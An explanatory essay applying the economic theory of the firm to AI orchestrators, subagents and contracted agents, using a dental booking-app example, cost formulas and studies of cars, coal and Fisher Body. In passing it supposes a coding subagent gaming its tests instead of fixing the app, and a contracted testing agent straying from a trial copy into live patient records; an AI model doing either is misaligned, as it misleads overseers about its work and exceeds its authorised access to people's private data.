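# The Theory of the Firm and the Boundaries of AI Agents That Absorb Other Agents

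## What would it mean for an AI agent to absorb another agent?

The theory of the firm is the part of economics that explains why companies exist and where they end. For example, it explains why a car maker may stamp its own body panels but buy its tyres. Economists use the term "firm boundary" for the line between the activities an organisation directs itself and those it buys from others. The question of where this boundary lies now comes up for software too. An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools on the way. It can hand out work to other agents and to people, and it directs some of them much more firmly than others.

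Suppose a small company wants a booking app for dental clinics and gives the job to an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents or people, and combines the results. The orchestrator starts several subagents to write the code. For security tests, it uses an agent run by a specialist firm, which charges per test. It also pays a human freelance designer to draw the screens. The subagents seem to be part of the orchestrator and the designer doesn't, but it is less clear whether the testing agent is part of it.

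### What passes between them

A subagent is an agent that an orchestrator starts, instructs and can stop. In Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, the main agent starts a subagent by writing it a task message. The subagent also gets a system prompt (standing instructions that define its role) and, by default, most of the main agent's tools and its permissions, so it can usually reach the same accounts and files. It doesn't see the earlier conversation. It works in its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, and sends back only a summary. While it works, the main agent can redirect or stop it, and can often resume it later with its history intact. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers down. A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the main agent's whole conversation, its tools and its model, so at first almost the only difference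 between them is the new task.

Even here, the main agent has limited authority over its subagents. Its messages do not count as the user's approval of a pending action, and they cannot change a subagent's permission settings. Only the user and the permission system have those powers. Anthropic also offers a looser arrangement called agent teams, in which a lead session assigns tasks and combines the results while its teammates message one another directly. The user can talk to any teammate without going through the lead.

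A contracted agent is one that another party runs and from which the orchestrator buys work. The orchestrator can see far less of it. Many such dealings use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, the protocol standardises a card that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with an identity and a state, the messages exchanged, and the artifacts that the task produces. Its designers assume that the contracted agent is opaque, meaning that the buyer gets no access to its tools, memory, model or plan.

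The orchestrator reads the tester's card, sends a task with a link to a trial copy of the booking app, follows the status updates and receives a report. The tester can reject the task, or pause it to ask for more information or for authorisation, such as a login. The orchestrator can try to cancel the task, but it can't change how the tester works.

Systems for agents to pay each other are catching up with the systems they use to exchange messages. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments by themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). In November 2026 the payments company Circle launched a managed payments service for software agents and expanded its own marketplace (EconoTimes, *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*). *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin,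 Leibo and colleagues, 2025) had described trade between agents as a new economic layer, and expected it to emerge without anyone designing it and to mix freely with the human economy.

The designer gets a brief, some brand files and a fee, and sends back drawings. She has other clients, she can turn down work, and much of what she knows about screens will never appear in a brief.

### A boundary drawn by control

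One way to decide what belongs to the orchestrator is to ask what it reliably controls. On this view, a thing is inside an agent's boundary if, across the situations likely to arise, it ends up in the state the agent chooses for it.

The idea has a philosophical ancestor. Dennett (1989), in *The Origins of Selves*, offered "You are what you control and care for" as a first approximation to where a self ends. A hermit crab picks up a discarded shell, and the shell moves inside the crab's boundary just as much as the shell a snail grows for itself. A beaver's dam belongs inside too. Someone might object that the beaver doesn't directly control the shape of its dam. Dennett's reply is that it doesn't control its limbs as directly as the nerve firings that move them, and nobody would draw the boundary inside the limbs. Indirect control is enough, then, which matters a good deal for AI agents,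 since they control nearly everything indirectly, by sending text to other software. (The control-based view keeps only the first half of Dennett's slogan. The caring comes back below, under goals.)

Roboticists have tried something close to literal absorption. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a robot identifies its own body among several agents by matching the movement it senses in itself with the movement it sees. When that distinction became less accurate, the robot's model of its own body got steadily worse until it no longer separated self from other. An orchestrator has no comparable inner sense of the testing agent, only its status updates.

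If control determines an agent's boundary, the boundary grows with the agent's power. An orchestrator that can only edit files has a small boundary. If it gets a cloud account, the boundary expands to include the servers it can start and shut down. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) provides a way to measure this control. It splits every interface between an agent and the world into a side the agent owns, such as its prompts and queries, and a side the environment owns, such as authorisation and limits on how often the agent may call a service. Where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, its control over some part of the world (its "empowerment") equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states it can bring about. Suppose the booking app's server can end up in any of eight configurations. An agent that can produce all eight has full authority, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits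 of control. If the hosting company's permissions confine it to two configurations, it has 1 bit, which is 2 bits short of full authority.

In Csaky's sense, which is more specific than control, an agent has absorbed a feature of its environment when the agent's own memory is enough to specify that feature exactly. Prediction pushes agents towards this, but Csaky proves that an agent can also make a feature perfectly predictable by overwriting it with a known state, without learning what was there before. The orchestrator might come to know the tester well enough to predict its reports, or it might narrow the order form until only one report is possible and learn none of the tester's skill.

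Hired agents pose a problem for the control-based view. The orchestrator sends the tester an order and nearly always gets a good report. If that counts as control, then anything dependable and for sale falls inside the buyer's boundary, including the electricity company, and a bigger budget makes a bigger agent. The tester would also sit inside the boundaries of all its other customers at the same time. If it doesn't count as control, the reason must be something other than reliability, because a subagent that writes buggy code is less dependable than a good tester and still looks like part of the orchestrator. The difference is that the orchestrator has no say over whatever the tester's order leaves open, such as which model runs the tests, what the tester remembers afterwards, and whether it takes the next job.

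*«Boundaries», Part 3a* avoids the problem with a rival definition that leaves out reach. It defines a boundary as the part of a living system that roughly cuts off its inside, causally, from the rest of the world, where boundary and inside together make decisions that keep the arrangement going. The tester's workings sit behind such a barrier, and no amount of spending moves them into the orchestrator. But an orchestrator that shuts down when the app ships does little to keep itself going, so it may have no boundary at all by this definition. Control is a more useful starting point for working out who directs whom, provided it covers what the orders leave open as well as what they specify.

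### The economists' version of the question

Managers tell people inside a company what to do, but the company has to find outside suppliers and agree on prices with them. As a 21-year-old touring Ford and General Motors plants, Ronald Coase came to ask why firms exist if markets allocate work so well, and why the whole economy isn't one firm if command works so well. *Cores and Seams*, an essay on crypto and AI, retells this story and applies his questions to an agent's choice between starting a subagent and buying from an outside service. The essay calls the inside of a command structure, where orders pass down, a "core". A "seam" is the join between two cores, where neither side can command the other and everything is negotiable.

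Coase's own answer, published in 1937, was that whether a firm buys work or directs it internally depends on cost. Buying involves transaction costs on top of the price, because the buyer has to find a supplier, bargain, check the work and enforce the deal. Directing work inside a firm has coordination costs, which include communication, supervision and managers' mistakes. A firm grows until one more job costs as much to direct as to buy. On this account, the orchestrator hires the tester because an outside test costs less in total than starting a subagent and supervising it through the same work.

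The other answer starts from contracts, which never cover everything that may happen. When neither the contract nor the law settles how an asset such as a machine should be used, its owner decides. Economists call this power residual control rights. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of the firm on it, in which the firm extends as far as its owner's right to make these decisions. Instructions to AI systems are also incomplete. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty of specifying what an AI should optimise with the unavoidable incompleteness of contracts.

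The two literatures line up roughly as follows.

| In the theory of the firm | Among AI agents | In the booking-app job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | Orchestrator, with what it directs | The agent in charge of the build |
| Employee or division | Subagent | The agents writing code |
| Supplier | Contracted agent | The security tester |
| Owner | Whoever holds residual control | Normally the company that ordered the app |

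The designer counts as a supplier, as freelancers usually do, though a freelancer who takes orders by the hour starts to look like an employee. In the bottom row, the orchestrator in a system like Claude Code is more like a manager who runs a department for someone else than an owner, because it gives orders but can't grant approvals. *From the Boundary of the Firm to the Boundary of the Agent* (Guarraci, 2026) draws the units differently, treating any group that shares enough representation, policy and governance as a single decision-making unit, whether its members are people, teams or software.

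### Three meanings of "boundary"

People use the word for at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Legal ownership concerns who holds title to an agent and who answers for the damage it does. Hadfield and Koh point out that corporate law creates firms. When they wrote in 2025, AI agents had no comparable system of identity and registration. They discuss two ways to supply one. The law could tie every agent that enters a contract to an identified person or company that answers for its actions, or it could give agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. The first approach would presumably tie the orchestrator and its subagents to the company that ordered the app, and the tester to the firm that runs it.

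Effective control of an agent is the power to decide in practice what it does, including in situations its instructions don't cover. The agent's owner doesn't always have this power. Suppose the testing firm loses every customer but one, and lets the orchestrator choose its agent's model, tools and memory. The firm still owns the agent, but the orchestrator now controls it. The company may also own its orchestrator outright and still fail to keep it to its instructions. Hadfield and Koh think it unclear what technical means users will have to control reliably what an agent can do. An orchestrator absorbs, or incorporates, a separate agent when it gains effective residual control over that agent, whoever owns it.

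Unity of goals concerns whether the parts work towards the same end. This is a central question in biology. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) asks how a coherent individual arises from cells and organs that are competent agents in their own settings. The parts don't need a commander to have this unity. In Dennett's example, a termite colony builds mounds and sends out raiding parties without a master plan, while each termite goes about its own business. Control doesn't guarantee unity either, since the orchestrator could stop a coding subagent at any second and that subagent might still be gaming its tests instead of fixing the app. The designer, whom nobody owns and who takes few orders, may be more committed to the result than any of the software agents.

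The choice between these meanings affects who gets blamed. Dennett noticed that people also shrink their boundaries to disown things they have done: "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." A company could do the same with its agents. If the security tester strays from the trial copy into a clinic's live patient records, the company can produce the contract and say that the tester was never part of its system. That would be correct if it meant ownership, but whether the company controlled the tester depends on who set the limits of the test and who could have called it off.

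## When is it cheaper to direct work than to buy it?

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asked why managers direct work inside companies when prices can also coordinate production. Economists in the 1930s usually described an economy that ran itself. If one trade paid better than another, workers moved into it without being ordered to, until the difference disappeared. Coase pointed out that this described companies poorly, because a worker in a company moves from department Y to department X when a manager tells him to.

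### What it costs to use a market

Coase first rejected some simpler explanations for why firms exist. Some people might accept lower pay because they like taking orders, but Coase thought the wish to be one's own master was stronger. Others might like giving orders, but then managers would pay to do it, and nearly all of them are paid instead. The economist Frank Knight had argued that, because the world is uncertain, people with good judgement need to take charge and guarantee everyone else a wage. Coase replied that businesses can buy good judgement, since they all buy advice.

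His own explanation was the transaction costs of using a market. An orchestrator that bought every piece of the booking app from outside would have to find a price and negotiate a separate contract for the login page, for the calendar and for the reminder emails, and do both again whenever a clinic asked for a change.

One long contract would save some of the trouble of bargaining repeatedly, but the further ahead the buyer looks, the less she knows about what she will want. The supplier may not mind which of several things he ends up doing, but the buyer minds a great deal and can't choose yet. So they agree on the limits of the service and leave the details for her to settle later. Coase was willing to call the relationship a firm when the buyer directs the work in this way. An employee accepts one such contract, promising to obey within limits, instead of making a long series of separate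 bargains. Coase saw no hard line between employing and buying, only differences in how much the buyer directs the work. He also thought the arrangement mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer can describe most goods in advance.

A subagent works under something like this employment contract, and its system prompt and permissions set the limits. The security tester is hired to fill an order, so changing the plan requires a new order.

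Taxes and fees can also make it cheaper to direct work than to buy it. Coase noticed that a sales tax makes firms larger than they would otherwise be, because it falls on a purchase but not on the same work done inside a firm. A marketplace that charged a fee on every payment between agents would presumably make orchestrators larger too.

### The rule that fixes the boundary

Coase also asked why one giant firm doesn't do everything. The economy is far from that extreme. In their survey of the evidence, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) estimate that transactions inside US firms are worth about as much as transactions in US markets.

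Coase argued that organising gets harder as a firm grows. Directing one more transaction may cost more, and managers may make more mistakes about where to put people and machines. Some inputs may also cost a large firm more, for example because able people would rather run a small business than a department. He expected costs to rise faster when the work is spread over many places or varies a lot. Eventually, directing one more job is no cheaper than buying it or leaving another firm to organise it.

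Suppose the booking app breaks into twelve similar tasks, and the orchestrator can give each one to a subagent or buy it from a contracted agent. Directing the kth task inside costs 2 + 0.5k dollars, so the first costs $2.50 and the twelfth would cost $8. (The cost climbs because the orchestrator has more work in progress to keep track of.) Buying a task costs a price of $4 plus a transaction cost of $3. The orchestrator should keep tasks inside as long as

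2 + 0.5k ≤ 4 + 3,

which holds up to k = 10. The tenth task costs exactly $7 either way, and the example assumes that ties stay inside. The ten inside tasks cost $47.50 in total and the two bought ones cost $14, so the whole job costs $61.50. Doing all twelve inside would cost $63, and buying all twelve would cost $84.

If a standard way to order and check work cuts the transaction cost to $1, buying a task costs $5 and the inequality holds only up to k = 6. The orchestrator then buys six tasks instead of two, and the job costs $52.50. If it still kept ten tasks inside, the job would cost $57.50.

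More generally, if the kth task costs a + bk inside, the price is p and the transaction cost is t, the number of tasks worth keeping inside is

k* = (p + t − a) / b.

The boundary depends heavily on b, the rate at which organising costs climb. If each extra task added a dollar instead of 50 cents, only five tasks would stay inside at the original transaction cost. If the costs didn't climb at all, every task would stay inside. The price and the transaction cost enter the formula only as a sum. If the sellers cut their price from $4 to $2, the boundary would move as far as it did with the better ordering system, and an observer who saw only the boundary couldn't tell which had happened. A technology that lowers both the cost of buying and the cost of organising can move the boundary either way, as Coase noted about the telephone.

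### What makes some work expensive to buy

Coase's rule gives no way to tell in advance which tasks will be expensive to buy. Oliver Williamson worked on this problem from the early 1970s, and economists call the result transaction-cost economics.

Williamson assumed that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they try to choose sensibly but can't foresee everything, so their contracts have gaps. He also assumed that some people are opportunistic, and will mislead a partner or go back on the spirit of a deal when it benefits them. Either failing would do much less harm without the other, because people with perfect foresight could write a contract that covered everything, and honest partners could settle each gap fairly when they came to it.

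How much trouble to expect from a transaction depends above all on asset specificity, the extent to which the deal needs relationship-specific investment. This is spending that is worth much more with one partner than with any other. Uncertainty about what the buyer will need adds to the trouble, and how often the two sides deal with each other also matters.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the danger with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase cost works out at $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the only other publisher who could use it there would pay $3,500 a day. The first publisher can now plead that business is bad and offer, say, $4,000,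 and the printer will probably accept because the other publisher would pay less.

Economists call this hold-up, where one side demands better terms because the other has already invested and now depends on it. The publisher can extract at most the $2,000 gap between the agreed rent and the next best offer. Klein and colleagues call this gap the appropriable quasi-rent.

The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that has no press tonight loses tomorrow's edition, so the printer could charge more by claiming to need expensive repairs. Klein and colleagues think this helps explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since book publishers plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. Even if hold-up never happens, the fear of it wastes resources, because people pay for standby equipment or avoid specialised investments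 that would have been worthwhile.

Suppose the security tester spends a month tuning its agent to the company's private codebase. The agent builds test scripts and stores notes on where bugs tend to occur. This work is worth little to the tester's other customers, so the company could now press for a discount. But the company also depends on the tester. If a replacement would need $2,000 worth of time to learn the same codebase, the tester can charge up to about $2,000 extra in total before the company would do better to switch. This can happen even if the tester's agent isn't greedy, because the firm behind it sets the price.

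A subagent needs the same scripts and notes, but it doesn't charge for its work, and the orchestrator can pass its notes on to the next subagent. However, the company may come to depend on the model's vendor instead. If it builds everything around one vendor's model, it has made a relationship-specific investment in that vendor, who can raise the price.

The tester gets more chances to bargain when requirements are uncertain. If the clinics keep changing their minds about how patients log in, the orchestrator has to amend its order each time, and the tester can ask for more money. With a subagent, the orchestrator can change the instructions in one message. For a standard job that rarely changes, such as checking that pages load properly on a phone, neither side has much to exploit, so buying should work well.

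Needing the same work often strengthens the case both for directing it and for buying it. A company that needs a security test every night can spread the cost of building its own tester over hundreds of runs. But regular orders also give an outside tester something to lose. Klein and colleagues argue that a supplier will keep its word if the extra profit it expects from a customer's future orders is more than it could gain now by breaking it. Suppose the tester could gain $2,000 by breaking its word and expects $100 of extra profit a month. If it expects the orders to continue for three years, it has $3,600 to lose (ignoring interest), so it should keep its word. If it expects only six more months of orders, it has $600 to lose.

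This safeguard fails if both sides know which order is the last. The tester has no reason to behave well on that order, so behaving well on the one before it brings no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. An orchestrator that shuts down when the app ships has this problem, unless the company that owns it carries a reputation from one job to the next.

In the numerical example, the risk of hold-up should be counted in the $3 transaction cost. If that risk adds $2 to each purchase, buying costs $9 a task, and the orchestrator should keep all twelve tasks inside.

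Klein and colleagues argued that hold-up leads to common ownership, but only under an assumption they called crucial, which is that the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of running things inside the firm as investments become more specific. This isn't obviously true, because an employee with rare skills can also hold up an employer. Lafontaine and Slade complain that transaction-cost theorists often don't explain how a firm prevents this. The assumption looks safer for subagents because they can't resign.

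### Evidence from cars and coal

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, found that Ford and General Motors were significantly more likely to make a component themselves if it had taken more engineering effort, or if it fitted only their own cars. They studied 133 components using data from 1976, and allowed for differences between the two companies and between subsystems of the car. They counted a component as made in-house if the carmaker produced at least 80% of it. Development costs were secret, so they had a design engineer at one of the carmakers rate the engineering effort behind each component on a ten-point scale. A second engineer's ratings correlated at 0.8 with the first's.

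Monteverde and Teece attribute this to know-how. A supplier who helps develop a part learns a lot at the carmaker's expense, and the carmaker can't simply hand that knowledge to a rival supplier. A contracted agent that fills its memory with a customer's codebase would create a similar problem. They remark in their conclusion (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022) that the hazard seemed absent in Japan, where carmakers were less integrated and cooperated closely with their suppliers.

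A weakness of the study is that engineering effort measures how complicated a part is as well as how much specialised knowledge it needs. In 1989, Masten, Meehan and Snyder tried to separate the effects of know-how and equipment, using 118 components from the three big US carmakers. Specialised know-how made in-house production significantly more likely, but specialised equipment didn't. That may be because a carmaker can own the special tools and let a supplier use them.

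Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and US electric utilities, comparing the length of each commitment with how specific the investments were to the relationship. The extreme case is a power plant built at the mouth of a mine, with boilers designed for that mine's coal, where neither would exist without the other. Where specific investments mattered more, the two sides committed themselves for longer at the start. Long contracts can evidently serve some of the purposes of a merger, so a researcher who counts only mergers will miss part of the effect. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, largely confirmed the pattern, though not every result fitted the theory.

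A utility may plan its investments and contracts together, so a correlation between them doesn't establish that one causes the other. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, partly addressed this problem by studying the effects of the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, a US pollution law that affected how utilities bought coal. Kacker used a difference-in-difference design, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in a group affected less or not at all. The results supported the prediction that contracts respond when investments become less specific.

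Lafontaine and Slade sorted results like these by type of specific investment. The counts below come from their tables, and some studies appear in more than one row.

| Kind of investment | Example | Results | Significantly more integration | Significantly less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical capital | Tools for one buyer's parts | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Human capital | Training useful to one firm | 7 | 6 | 1 |
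| Dedicated assets | A part that only one firm buys | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Site | A power plant beside a mine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | A part that must arrive on schedule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| General measures | Few firms offer the same product | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 25 results, 18 are significant in the predicted direction. The only significant result in the opposite direction comes from a study of footwear makers and their retailers. Complex products and uncertain conditions were also mostly associated with more integration. Lafontaine and Slade concluded that "the weight of the evidence is overwhelming", and *The Make-or-Buy Decision Revisited*, a more recent review, finds that the basic explanation still holds.

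"Overwhelming" seems right for the evidence on the direction of the effect, but a bit strong for the evidence on its cause. Most of the studies compare different transactions at a single point in time, and many rely on managers' own ratings of how specialised something is. Lafontaine and Slade also point out that specific investment should matter only when the contract has gaps, but researchers have usually tested the two factors separately. The few who tested them together found support for the combined effect.

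### The dispute over Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is less well supported than the statistical evidence. In 1919 carmakers were moving from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required special stamping machines. That year General Motors (GM) signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, a body maker run by several brothers.

According to Klein and colleagues, GM promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, so that Fisher could invest without worrying that GM would go elsewhere. To stop Fisher from exploiting this promise, the contract set the price at cost, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%. Fisher also couldn't charge GM more than it charged other carmakers, or more than the average market price for similar bodies. Price disputes had to go to arbitration.

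Demand for closed cars then grew quickly, and by 1924 they made up more than 65% of GM's output. GM thought it was paying too much and complained that Fisher refused to build body plants next to GM's assembly plants. Under a cost-plus contract, a supplier can make more money when its production costs are higher. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926, and Klein and colleagues concluded that it did so to escape hold-up.

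Coase didn't believe that opportunism explained GM's purchase of Fisher Body. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, says that Coase had considered and rejected this explanation before 1937. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, called the standard story "factually incorrect". GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought the other 40% in 1926. Klein and colleagues had mentioned the 60% stake in a footnote, where they argued that the Fisher brothers kept control anyway. But Coase also denied that Fisher had put its plants in the wrong places or used inefficient methods, and the original story depended on both.

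Others looked for a different motive for the merger. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies trusted each other beforehand, and they think GM wanted to coordinate production and inventories better. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, used documents from the time to argue that GM first invested to get the Fisher brothers' skills, and that it bought the rest of the company partly because it feared they were about to leave. According to *The holdup game* (2020), a history of the idea, in 1934 William du Pont described a threat by the brothers to leave GM together as "almost a hold up". GM had owned all of Fisher for eight years by then, so ownership evidently hadn't ended its dependence on the brothers.

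Coase was still disputing the case in 2006, when he published another article on it. According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), he maintained that the hold-up "never happened" and scolded economists for trusting theory without checking the facts. In *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), Klein accepts that all the plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1924 stood next to GM's assembly plants. But he argues that refusing to build there was only the threat, and that Fisher carried out the hold-up when it negotiated with GM in 1922.

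Coase seems to have the stronger argument. The badly placed plants were the most concrete part of the original story, and Klein has conceded that Fisher didn't build them. Klein's remaining claim is much harder to check, because a hold-up can look like hard bargaining from the outside. The case is probably weak evidence for either side. Lafontaine and Slade left it out of their tables because most of the articles about it are qualitative, so the statistical evidence doesn't depend on it.

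### Could transaction costs explain any boundary?

The Fisher Body quarrel illustrates a more general complaint that transaction costs are very hard to observe. If a company makes a part itself, an economist can say that buying it must have cost more. If the company later sells the plant, the economist can say that buying must have become cheaper. Because this reasoning fits any boundary, it can't explain why a firm has the one it does. The difficulty of measuring transaction costs may partly explain why, as Coase said in 1970, people often cited his 1937 paper but seldom used it.

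Williamson's version is easier to test because a researcher can rate how specialised a part is without knowing who makes it. The theory would be weakened if companies were no more likely to keep specialised, unpredictable work in-house, or to protect it with long contracts, than routine work. It would also be weakened if contracts stayed the same after a law made investments less specific, but Kacker's study found that they changed.

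In 1991 Masten, Meehan and Snyder studied 74 pieces of work in a naval shipbuilding project. Unusually, they could estimate the cost of organising work inside the firm, using managers' hours and pay. The firm tended to keep work that required specialised skills inside, as Williamson would expect, but mainly because this work cost less to manage inside rather than because it cost more to buy. If orchestrators are similar, they will keep codebase-specific tasks with subagents because the subagents already have the files and instructions, and hold-up may matter little.

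The US car industry in the 1980s also fits the theory poorly. Carmakers copied Japanese methods and began to work more closely with their suppliers, which should have made investments more specific to each relationship and led carmakers to produce more in-house. Instead, they often bought more from outside. In Susan Helper's surveys of suppliers, the average contract grew from 1.2 years in 1984 to 2.3 years in 1989, and the share of contracts longer than three years rose from 4% to 40%.

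A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that longer contracts and repeat business protected both sides, which fits Joskow's results on coal. But if long contracts, reputation and common ownership all count as solutions to hold-up, almost any arrangement will confirm the theory unless someone can predict which solution a company will choose.

Orchestrators should be easier to study than carmakers because a developer could assign tasks at random to subagents and contracted agents, which no carmaker would accept. The developer could rate each task beforehand for how much private context it needs and how likely its specification is to change, then compare the full costs of both options, including failed work and renegotiation. If buying were no worse for tasks that need a lot of private context than for routine ones, that would count against the transaction-cost explanation, at least for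 agents. Observing what orchestrators choose would be less informative, since an orchestrator might start subagents only because its developer made that the default, regardless of cost.

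## Why does ownership matter when contracts have gaps?

Coase distinguished firms from markets by the orders that managers give. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected that employers have no special power to give orders. An employer who wants a letter typed can only ask a worker to type it, and fire or sue him if he refuses. A shopper has the same power over a grocer, because he can shop elsewhere or sue over bad food. If Alchian and Demsetz were right, a company would have no more power over its staff than over its suppliers, so it would matter little whether it hired staff or bought from suppliers.

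Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, agreed that the employer and the shopper have the same sanctions. But an employer who fires the manager of a grocery store keeps the store and can hire someone else to run it, whereas a shopper who stops buying from the grocer also loses the use of the store. The manager's future at the store therefore depends on its owner, so he will take more notice of her than of any customer.

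The security tester in the booking-app job is in a similar position. Suppose it runs its tests on a rig consisting of a server, test scripts and a record of earlier bugs. If the testing firm owns the rig, the company that ordered the app loses the use of it by dropping the firm. The testing firm knows that if the company owns the rig instead, it can give another tester access the same day.

### What an owner gets

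Grossman and Hart had already developed the theory behind this reply in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They defined a firm as the assets it owns. A contract can give someone else specific rights over those assets, such as a publisher's right to a certain number of copies from a printer, but the owner keeps the residual rights. If the publisher later wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

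A buyer may not know in advance which rights it will need. A power company with a plant beside a coal mine could write a contract that lets it choose where the miners dig, but coal can have many impurities, and the company may not know which one will damage its boiler until the plant is running. If the problem turns out to be ash, a power company that owns the mine can order the miners to dig where the coal has less of it. If the mine's owner also owns the plant, he can have the boiler modified. When many such rights might matter, but each only in rare circumstances, buying the mine is cheaper than listing them all in a contract.

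Employment status matters little on this view. Some insurance companies sell through employees and others through self-employed agents who sell only one company's policies. Grossman and Hart treat the two arrangements as almost equally integrated if the company owns the client list in both. But an agent who owns his list can take his clients to a rival insurer.

Grossman and Hart complained, as Lafontaine and Slade did later, that transaction-cost economics doesn't explain why a supplier would behave any better as the buyer's employee. It also has trouble explaining why mergers ever do harm, and therefore why firms don't keep merging until only one is left. Suppose a company buys its supplier, keeps the old owner as manager, pays the same prices as before and gives him all of the subsidiary's profit. Nothing seems to have got worse, and the company can now step in whenever that would help.

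One argument is that a company that buys another can't promise to step in only when it would help. Residual rights are powers that nobody could list in advance, so no contract can limit their use to good occasions. The acquired company's manager knows that his new boss may use them against him, so he puts less effort into the business. A merger therefore gives the buyer more room for opportunism and the seller less.

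Their model has two dates. At the first, the two sides agree who will own what, and each then makes investments that no contract can specify, perhaps because a court couldn't verify them. Learning a customer's codebase thoroughly is one example. At the second date, both sides know what needs doing and bargain over it. They have the same information and bargaining costs nothing, so they always make the best use of what they have. Any loss comes from the earlier investments. Each side expects to share the benefits of its effort with the other, and the side without the asset has a worse fallback if the talks fail, so it has less reason to invest.

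Only one side can have the final say over a particular asset. In his retrospective *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Moore, one of the theory's founders, compares assets to bargaining chips, a comparison he credits to the economist Bengt Holmstrom. Giving a chip to one side means taking it from the other, so the benefit and the drawback of a merger have the same source. In earlier theories the two were unrelated, since the benefit was less hold-up and the drawback was something like overstretched managers.

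### Who should own the test rig?

Suppose the testing firm, the specialist, can invest an amount *i* in learning how the booking app works. The company, which owns the orchestrator, can invest an amount *j* in preparing the app for testing and learning to act on the reports. The investments cost *i*²/2 and *j*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The table shows what a unit of each investment is worth, in hundreds of dollars.

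| Investor | If they work together | If they part and the investor owns the rig | If they part and the other side owns it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Company | 14 | 10 | 0 |

When they bargain, each side gets what it could have earned alone, plus half of whatever they gain by working together. If the specialist owns the rig, it could earn 6*i* alone and the company could earn nothing. The specialist's payoff is

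6*i* + ½(10*i* + 14*j* − 6*i*) − *i*²/2 = 8*i* + 7*j* − *i*²/2.

An extra unit of *i* brings the specialist 8 and costs it *i*, so it stops at *i* = 8. The company's payoff is

½(10*i* + 14*j* − 6*i*) − *j*²/2 = 2*i* + 7*j* − *j*²/2,

so it stops at *j* = 7. The specialist's investment produces 10 × 8 − 8²/2 = 48 after costs, and the company's produces 14 × 7 − 7²/2 = 73.5. The total is 121.5.

If the company owns the rig instead, it could earn 10*j* alone and the specialist could earn nothing. The payoffs become

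specialist: ½(10*i* + 14*j* − 10*j*) − *i*²/2 = 5*i* + 2*j* − *i*²/2,

company: 10*j* + ½(10*i* + 14*j* − 10*j*) − *j*²/2 = 5*i* + 12*j* − *j*²/2.

Now *i* = 5 and *j* = 12. The specialist's investment produces 10 × 5 − 5²/2 = 37.5 and the company's produces 14 × 12 − 12²/2 = 96. The total is 133.5, so the company should own the rig.

Each investment equals the average of what a unit of it is worth inside the relationship and what it is worth outside. The company never leaves with the rig, but being able to do so raises its investment from 7 to 12. If a contract could require the best investments, they would be 10 and 14, and the total would be 148 whoever owned the rig.

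Both sides can gain if the specialist starts out with the rig and sells it. After its own costs, the specialist gets 81 with the rig and 36.5 without it, so it loses 44.5 by giving the rig up. The company gains 56.5 after its own costs, so a price of 50 would leave both better off.

The answer reverses if the rig is worth much less to the company on its own. Suppose other testers can hardly operate it, so a unit of the company's investment is worth 2 outside the relationship instead of 10. Nothing changes if the specialist owns the rig, and the total is still 121.5. But if the company owns it, the company now invests only (14 + 2)/2 = 8, which produces 14 × 8 − 8²/2 = 80. The total is 37.5 + 80 = 117.5, so the specialist should own the rig. (The two arrangements are equally good when the company's outside value is about 3.4.)

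### Indispensable people and matching assets

If only the specialist can operate the rig, the company's outside value is zero, and it invests 7 whether or not it owns the rig. The company's ownership would only discourage the specialist. Hart and Moore proved more generally that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it.

They found that it can be best for an indispensable person to own an asset even when he has nothing to invest. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one very rich passenger and nothing to anyone else. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the passenger's agreement to earn anything from his new skill. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the passenger and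 gets 120, which is enough to cover the 100 he spends.

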